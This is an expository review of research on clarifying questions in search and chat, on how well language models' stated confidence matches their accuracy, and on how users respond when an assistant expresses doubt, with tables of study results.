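Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, tested the effect of quality directly. Zou (2021), in *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions*, a doctoral thesis, gives the detailed figures. The 106 participants, students and staff at two universities, chose from five search tasks, such as learning about the facilities at an airport, and bookmarked the pages they thought relevant. One group had a plain search page. The other had a copy of Bing's box, with questions that two experts had written at three levels of quality. For someone looking for the scientific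 name of the Idaho state flower, the questions were:

- *Off-topic:* what do you want to know about the Idaho state flag?
- *Related but not useful:* what do you want to know about the Idaho state flower? (Growing seasons, growing conditions, history, colour or year adopted.)
- *Useful:* the same question about the flower, but with "scientific name" among the answers.

The last two questions have the same wording, and one is useful only because of the answer options it offers. Both would have been useful to someone who wanted to know the flower's colour. A search engine has no direct access to what the user wants, so it can only estimate the chance that a question is good.

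The table compares searches without a question with what happened after people clicked an answer.

| | No question | Off-topic | Related, not useful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages found per results page | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Ranking quality of the results (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Seconds spent on the results page | 56 | 37 | 34 | 74 |
| Share of questions that users clicked | – | 10.6% | 16.8% | 61.9% |

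People found 60% more relevant pages after a useful clarifying question than without one, but almost none after an off-topic question. People who clicked on middling questions found about as many relevant pages as people who saw no question, and did so in less time, although Zou and colleagues call these questions harmful too.

Some of the benefit of a useful question probably came from the experts' knowledge of the tasks, because each answer ran a search with a query they had prepared. The search engine was also basic, ranking an old collection of web pages with a standard keyword method. Useful questions might help less with a better search engine.

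Over a whole task, the harm from poor questions largely disappeared. People who clicked answers in sessions without any useful question found 2.5 relevant pages, about as many as people who saw no questions (2.4) but fewer than people who clicked in sessions with a useful one (3.2). They also needed more queries, 4.5 on average instead of 3.2. Even a poor question can contain a helpful hint, and one participant said that a question had reminded them of a state's name.

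Satisfaction followed a similar pattern. The average rating was 2.88 without questions and 3.26 when people clicked in a session that included a useful one, a statistically significant difference. The ratings when people clicked but saw no useful question (3.14) and when they ignored every question (about 2.7) did not differ significantly from 2.88. But when asked whether the system had helped, 54% of people who clicked in sessions with no useful question said it had not, compared with 30% when there had been a useful one.

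### Whether a poor question does lasting harm

A poor question may also make people less willing to answer the next one. In Zou's study, participants clicked 74% of useful questions if they had seen only useful ones, but 50% after an off-topic question and 47% after a related but useless one. Some of this drop may reflect waning interest, because a question that follows another comes later in the search. Across all levels of quality, people clicked 40% of the questions shown with their first query and 11% of those shown with their fourth.

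In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, a second study published in 2023, Zou, Sun and colleagues paid 89 people recruited online to do similar search tasks, and randomized the order of good and poor questions. For the task about Bellevue in Washington, a good question asked which Bellevue the participant meant, and a poor one asked what the participant wanted to know about the hospital in New York.

People were still willing to answer a good question after a poor one. Among sessions with an early poor question, the click rate was 61% if a good question came later and 12% if another poor one did. Satisfaction with the session hardly recovered, however. On a five-point scale, it averaged 2.97 when a poor question followed a poor one, 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one, and 3.33 both when the two questions were good and when there were no questions. These differences suggest some lasting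 harm but don't establish it, because they are small compared with the variation between people and a long session could count under several of these patterns.

The second study also compared asking after every query with showing only questions of one quality and hiding the rest.

| | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant pages found | Relevant pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3.33 | 1.86 | 1.7 |
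| A question every time, including good ones | 3.32 | 2.47 | 1.4 |
| Only good questions | 3.65 | 2.96 | 2.0 |
| Only poor questions | 3.00 | 2.17 | 1.9 |

People were slower with constant questions than with none, and faster and more satisfied when they saw only good questions. But people who saw only poor questions were nearly as fast as those who saw only good ones, so speed may depend more on the number of questions than on their quality. The effect of poor questions appears mainly in the satisfaction ratings. Zou, Sun and colleagues mark none of the differences in this table as statistically significant.

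To show only the good questions, a search engine has to recognise them in advance. The same researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would click on a question. It was right 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for always or never predicting a click. Without data on how long the user's mouse had hovered over earlier questions, its accuracy fell to 52%, so it would probably help little with the first question, the one people are most likely to answer. The model also predicts only clicks, and people sometimes click on questions that don't help them.

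### Why answering many questions doesn't show they were worthwhile

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, found that people in a paid online product search experiment answered 11 to 21 questions on average before stopping, which might reassure designers. Crowd workers read an Amazon product description, which then disappeared, and the system tried to find the product by asking whether one term after another was relevant to it. The workers could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and could stop at any time.

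The two averages come from two versions of the system. One corrected the workers' wrong answers before using them, and the other used all the answers as given, including the roughly 12% that were wrong.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
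| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People answered almost twice as many questions in the version that worked worse, so the count mostly measures how long the search took. A system that asked better questions would have got fewer answers. The workers also had no search box to use instead. At about seven seconds each, 11 questions take about 80 seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary search would have been quicker, because no comparison group searched without questions.

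People may also answer more questions than they consider reasonable. In a similar test in *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 crowd workers answered an average of nine questions per product, but said afterwards that they were willing to answer six. In Zou's web searches, where people could continue the task without answering, they were ignoring nearly nine in ten questions by the fourth query.

### Optional and blocking questions

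Chat assistants have a stronger reason to ask than search engines do. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain* points out that a conversational system can often return only one result, so it can't cover several meanings with a list of links. But if the assistant asks before it answers, the user gets nothing until they reply. This delays everyone, including users whose request the assistant had understood, whereas an optional question takes only a glance from a user who doesn't need it.

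Zou's figures allow a rough estimate of how much users gain from being free to ignore questions. Suppose a search engine shows 100 useful questions and 100 off-topic ones. Users click 62 of the useful ones, and each click gains them about 0.44 relevant pages compared with seeing no question. They click 11 of the off-topic ones and lose about 0.66 pages each time. Overall, they gain about 20 pages. If they had to answer all 200 questions, with the same effect per answer, they would lose 22 pages. Most of that difference comes from users' judgement about which questions to skip.

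The estimate is probably too pessimistic for chat, because a chat user can correct a poor question by typing "neither, I mean the city". The question then wastes a turn but doesn't necessarily send the assistant in the wrong direction. In a newer chat experiment, *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, though they did not trust the assistant significantly more. The experiment compared chats with and without questions, not good questions with poor ones, so it doesn't show how much harm poor questions do in chat.

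An assistant can also give its best answer and add an optional question, but users may overlook the question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes two small studies of health chatbots that asked users for more context. In the first, all or nearly all participants answered the questions. In the second, where the chatbot's responses tended to be longer and some questions came mid-response, only one participant in ten replied directly. Another took the questions for "rhetorical questions to consider".

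## How accurate models' stated confidence is: ConfidenceBench and LifeEval

A chat assistant that checks with its user only when it is unsure needs a confidence score, and stated confidence is the easiest one to get from a language model. Two tests from 2026 measured how far developers can rely on it. ConfidenceBench compared 15 models on questions that ranged from arithmetic to facts no model could know. LifeEval used questions for which anyone can work out the true odds from a published table.

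### ConfidenceBench

As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues explain in *Confidence Bench* (2026), the test has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- *Spatial reasoning:* where does a marble end up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table?
- *Exact arithmetic:* what is the third decimal digit of √867 multiplied by √456, to the nearest whole number?
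- *Word lookup:* which word comes fifth in chapter seven of the second Harry Potter novel?
- *Unknowable facts:* what colour was a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

The researchers keep the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which also stops outsiders from checking them.

Each question ends with a request for an answer letter and a confidence score, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Every model answered the whole set three times. If a model refused or gave no readable answer, the researchers assigned it a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hard questions look better than they are.

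They scored the numbers with the Brier score, where lower is better, and compared them with a "calibrated-random" baseline. This is the score of a guesser who picks an option at random and always states 25%. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, so the average is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that, but the baseline is harder to beat than it looks. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.214. The guesser does better because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 69% chance. A more informative comparison is between each model's score and the score it would get by always stating its own average accuracy. For an average accuracy of *a*, that score is *a*(1 − *a*), shown in the last column.

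| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
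| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this measure, the best models' stated confidence is very informative. But Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about the same if it had stated 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant 55%. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they bore little relation to whether its answers were right.

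ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. Their evidence for that pair is thin. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only in the unrounded Brier scores, and each model's score varied far more than that between runs. But the general point holds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally accurate, yet their *calibration error* was about 10 and 20 percentage points. (Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence.)

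Larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models were not always better than older ones, and one example is Flash-Lite, among Google's most recent.

The better models were underconfident on the questions about unknowable facts. They stated 25% but were right more often, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. The prompt had told them that 25 meant a guess, so they may have followed the instruction without estimating their chance of being right.

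The human volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. The result shows that a person can achieve a Brier score near 0.10, but one volunteer's score is little evidence of how well people in general would do.

### LifeEval

An ordinary quiz question has one right answer, so a single reply can't show whether "70%" was a good estimate. Researchers have to pool many replies, and they often have to judge which questions are hard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by asking about lifespans. In a typical question, they tell the model that an American man has lived to at least 25, then ask it to guess his age at death and estimate the chance that the guess is within five years of the truth.

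The US Social Security Administration publishes the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers could calculate the right confidence for any guess. If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, the probability that it is right is

*p* = Σ *Sᵢ* × *qᵢ*, summed over every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*.

Here *Sᵢ* is the chance that the person reaches age *i*, given their sex and current age, and *qᵢ* is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. A model that guesses 78 with a margin of five years should state the total chance of death at ages 73 to 83. The researchers asked 808 such questions, varying the sex, the starting age and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years), which changes only the difficulty. Even a perfect forecaster would be right only 57% of the time on average.

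Michael and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they filed their analysis plan beforehand, and they reported where they departed from it. The main change was to score each guess by its true probability instead of marking it right or wrong as planned. They also dropped 54 responses, across all their tests, in which a model had written something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

The eleven models tested guessed about equally well, with average accuracy ranging from 48% to 55%, close to the ceiling. Their confidence differed much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53% confidence on average and was right 54% of the time, whereas Claude Haiku 3 stated 80% and was right 53% of the time. Michael and colleagues class five of the models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The confidence of these five tracked the true odds closely, with an average correlation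 of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

The models as a group were too confident on the hard questions and not confident enough on the easy ones:

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Between the two rows, the true probability rises by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rises by only 46. Any score that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

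Some models had probably seen the life tables in training. A language model acting as judge found clear signs of memorised figures in 22% of responses, and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers left out every response with such signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses showed almost none, but it was still well calibrated overall, so memorisation can't be the only reason the reasoning models did better.

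The researchers also gave the models five existing question sets. Across all the tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The same questions could make one model overconfident and another underconfident. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86% and it got 36% right, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 82% and got 97% right.

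Subtracting nine points from every score wouldn't fix this. In the LifeEval figures, that would still leave the hardest questions at 25% when the true figure is 10%, and it would move the easiest from 80% to 71%, further below the true 92%. How much the errors matter depends on the threshold. An assistant that asks the user when its confidence is below 90% would rightly ask about the one-year guesses despite their inflated scores, but it would also ask needlessly about most of the 20-year ones. GPT-4o's scores on the logic puzzles are more dangerous, because they come close to the threshold on questions it usually gets wrong.

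### Results on newer models

Neither test includes a model from the second half of 2026, but two more recent results do, both from harder tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), models guessed an author's age from the text. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini, so confidence depended much more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

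In the newest result, from November, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each problem and then worked on them until 1 September. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

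| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 50% every time. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem for a full proof. For example, the model's work on the problem it had rated at 90% ended in a set of inequalities it could not prove.

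The researchers' method of choosing problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A forecaster that picks only the problems it thinks it can solve will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated, and its correct predictions that it would fail on others won't be counted. A list drawn up by someone else would be a fairer test. The model was also forecasting how it would do on work it had not yet done, which is a different task from judging an answer it has just given.

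### Why stated confidence goes wrong

Most benchmarks reward guessing because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the model's average score only when it had more than a 50% chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up answers wouldn't outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

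*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The second cause it gives is that developers train models on people's ratings of their responses, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can therefore earn better ratings by sounding sure.

The argument about grading explains why models answer when they should not. It explains inaccurate stated confidence only indirectly, because a benchmark that ignores stated confidence does nothing to make it accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding only correct answers. In mathematics, its accuracy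 rose from 59% to 64%, but its calibration error stayed above 30 points. On other subjects, its calibration error grew from 47 to 52 points.

Wang and colleagues also found that stated confidence bunches at a few high values. Three small models stated less than 50% in fewer than one response in 20, and even their wrong answers mostly had high scores. Bunching makes this overconfidence hard to train away. A developer can use reinforcement learning, which also taught NJFun when to confirm, and subtract the squared gap between confidence and outcome from the reward. A model that states 95% and is wrong then loses 0.90, whereas it would lose 0.04 if it had stated 20%. But the model learns only from the numbers it tries. If it states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100, it will almost never try 20% and receive the smaller penalty. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any particular number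 shrinks in proportion as the model states that number less often.

In the experiment, this kind of training reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B, but the model's stated confidence was still usually one of a few high numbers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39% and its confidence by only 10%.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three small open models. They fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In the model they examined most closely, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had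 not mentioned confidence.

They fitted a second formula to predict the confidence the model would state. The weights in each formula define a direction in the space of possible activations. If both formulas used the same information, the cosine similarity between their directions would be near 1. The similarity was below 0.04, where 0 means unrelated. So the activations contained a fairly good estimate of accuracy, but the model's stated confidence depended on something else.

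How the developer asks for confidence also seems to matter. In a related measurement, the directions for accuracy and confidence were weakly aligned (up to +0.26) when the model only had to rate its confidence, but opposed (down to −0.63) when it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort a hard problem takes as a sign that it is doing well. The models they studied had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the same geometry may not hold in the largest models.

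### What steering and training have gained

If the internal estimate is good, one remedy is to make the model state it. Miao and Ungar used *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes. Adding the pattern for high confidence raises the stated number, and subtracting it lowers the number. For each question they first read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, and then steered by however much would usually make it state that figure. On a set of mathematics problems, calibration error fell as follows:

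| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |

These gains are large, but they overstate how well the method would work in a live assistant, because each figure averages 50 confidence statements per question. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models lack. A designer with that access could skip the steering and compare the internal estimate with the threshold directly.

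To reduce the bunching, Wang and colleagues added a training stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers were right, the target was 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that it would get used to stating low and middling confidence. They trained it on the confidence targets for all the responses, but on the reasoning from only the correct ones.

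| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.4 points | 0.72 | 46.9 points | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards calibration | 14.5 points | 0.82 | 31.2 points | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT first, then the same | 8.6 points | 0.86 | 18.2 points | 0.71 |

Accuracy did not fall, and CalibSFT improved both measures with all five versions of reinforcement learning tested. But the training questions were all mathematical, and CalibSFT helped much less on other subjects. An error of 18 points is still large for an assistant with a threshold of 90%. Without the reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced the calibration error on other subjects but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so a model can learn to be less confident in general without learning which of its answers to doubt.

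Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a failed preregistered attempt to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57% were right. Cacioli had it answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he kept only the questions where its most common answer was correct. After training, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about the level of chance, and its accuracy fell to 50%. His preregistered rules required him to stop after these results.

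The filter had removed 893 questions, which were the ones with low confidence targets. Nearly every remaining example had a target close to 95%, so the model learned to say 95%. In a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question.

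On the test questions, the retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. A designer could use that split after relabelling the scores. But if an assistant took the scores at face value and checked with the user only when confidence was below 90%, about 114 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong and go unchecked. Accuracy was again 50%, lower than before the training, so the user would also have more errors to catch.

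### How many errors pass a 90% threshold

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives figures that allow the same count for two much stronger models. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, had models search a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. In the easier version, the folder held only the relevant documents. Suppose an assistant asks the user to check any answer it states at below 90%:

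| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 123 | 123 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 13 |
| Answers the user is asked to check | 0 | 26 |
| Wrong answers among those | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that pass unasked | 21 | 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer, and 98.5% on average. If those numbers had been accurate, about two answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. An assistant that checks with its user only when its confidence is below 90% would not have asked about any of them. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was close to accurate above 90%, and most of its errors were among its 26 less confident answers.

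In the harder version, the models had to find the evidence among irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol would have asked five times and caught 4 of its 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 would have asked 37 times and caught 14 of its 23 errors, not counting four wrong answers for which it gave no confidence score.

A 90% threshold is right if, for example, a check takes the user one minute, an error wastes ten, and the user catches every error when asked. In the easier version, relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would then take 210 minutes of the user's time, while checking all 123 answers would take 123 minutes, so the designer would do better to ignore the scores and have the assistant always ask. Claude Fable 5's scores are worth using. The user would spend 26 minutes on checks and lose 50 to five missed errors, a total of 76 minutes, compared with 123 for always asking and 130 for never asking.

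The true number of errors is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as a date in a different format. When Sánchez allowed for such differences, 46 more answers counted as right over the twelve test runs, or about four per run. With four fewer errors, relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would still lose 170 minutes.

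## "I'm not sure, but...": what users do when an assistant admits doubt

An assistant that is unsure of its answer can open with "I'm not sure, but" instead of stopping to ask, and let the user decide whether to check the answer. But users may ignore the warning and accept a wrong answer, or take it too seriously and reject a right one.

### A medical quiz with a doubtful assistant

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such warnings in a preregistered experiment with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and could look up anything. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A". These were real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked the questions so that half of the responses were wrong.

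- *No AI:* participants worked without the assistant.
- *No doubt:* every answer opened with "Yes" or "No".
- *First-person doubt:* half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- *Impersonal doubt:* half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The researchers chose at random which answers had a warning, so the warnings said nothing about which answers were wrong.

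| | No AI | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The first-person group differed significantly from the no-doubt group on all four measures, while the impersonal group did not differ significantly on any. All three groups rated the system about equally trustworthy, between 3.86 and 4.00. The people without AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

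Over-reliance explains most of the damage. When the AI was wrong, 65% of the people working without it answered correctly, compared with only 33% of those who saw its answer with no expression of doubt. The rest of that group accepted the error. When the AI was right, seeing its answer raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. First-person doubt improved accuracy mainly by making people accept fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted about half.

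People also did more of their own checking when the AI expressed doubt. In the first-person group, 34% said they had based their answer partly on their own web search when it did so, compared with 23% when it did not.

### Why first-person wording worked better

Kim and colleagues also compared answers with and without a warning within each group, in an exploratory analysis rather than the preregistered one.

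| Share of final answers that were correct | Answer had no warning | Answer had a warning |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal group, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

When the answer was right, 3 more people in 100 rejected it if it came with a first-person warning, and 12 more in 100 did if the warning was impersonal.

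The researchers attribute this to first-person messages engaging people more, as earlier work on persuasion had found. The participants also interpreted the two wordings differently. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group pointed to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). People may be more likely to check other sources if they think the system is weak than if they think the question has no clear answer.

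But the table suggests that the first-person group did better largely because it was more sceptical of wrong answers that had no warning. It got 44% of those questions right, compared with 33% in both the impersonal and the no-doubt groups. When an answer did have a warning, the impersonal wording changed people's answers more than the first-person wording did, whether the system was right or wrong. Hearing "I'm not sure" on some questions seems to have made people warier of the system in general, which would also explain why they were less willing to use it again.

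These findings rest on small differences. When the researchers compared the first-person and impersonal wordings directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. The experiment gives stronger evidence for preferring first-person doubt to no doubt than for preferring it to impersonal doubt.

### What users believe about the model's accuracy

Kim's warnings were random, so they can't show what happens when a warning reflects the model's actual confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied that with 301 people. Each read 40 answers with explanations from a language model and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence score, which they took from its token probabilities and did not show participants.

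In the first experiment, people read the explanations the models normally write. In the second, other people read explanations the researchers had prompted the models to write in one of three tones: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each tone appeared on answers of every confidence level. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the tone matched the model's confidence score. For GPT-3.5, for instance, "not sure" matched a score of 65% or less, and "sure" matched a score above 75%.

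| | Model's own score | Users, normal explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

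With normal explanations, users were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' confidence scores separated them fairly well. Wording the explanations to match the scores narrowed this gap between users and scores by about a third to two-thirds, depending on the model.

Nobody in the study used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence; the researchers simulated one by selecting ratings. They also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the figures for GPT-3.5 were 20 points and 0.65, still better than with normal explanations. The models are now old, and they got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the set over-represented questions they were unsure about.

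Asking a model to sound doubtful can also change its answer. When asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". But when told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ, then recommended a wrong option. Developers can avoid this problem by adding the warning as a fixed phrase, as Kim and colleagues did.

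### Longer explanations and the limits of a warning

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). The extra text made right and wrong answers alike more convincing, so a long explanation can offset a warning at the start of the answer.

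Better judgement did not lead to better answers, either. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. Those who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, about the same as the model. When people overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise people's accuracy.

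The likely reason is that these participants had only their own knowledge to rely on, and few were experts in the subjects covered, such as physics and law. Kim's participants could follow links and search the web. A warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't supply the right one, so it can improve the outcome only if the user has some other way to find it.

### One score, scores on steps, or marks on words

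A long answer may be reliable except in one place, and a single warning doesn't show where. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more specific warnings help. They gave 192 people, nearly all with university degrees, eight medical questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, and again half were wrong. Participants could open the sources or search the web.

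One group saw the answers alone. A second also saw a score for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87%". A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with a score. The fourth saw individual words coloured red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

| | No score | Single score | Scores on steps | Marks on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
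| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Marks on words significantly increased agreement with the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

The diagram made participants check answers less often. With it, they clicked a source link for 32% of answers and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when they saw no score. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a substitute for looking at outside evidence. The diagram still made participants less sure of their own answers, as did the single score.

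The most surprising result is that the single score failed even though it was informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, whereas three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who took "87% uncertain" as an 87% chance of error would have chosen the other answer. People reacted to the scores, and reported searching the web for about half of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. But searching often didn't lead them to the correct answer, perhaps because the questions were hard. Some said they didn't understand where the score came from.

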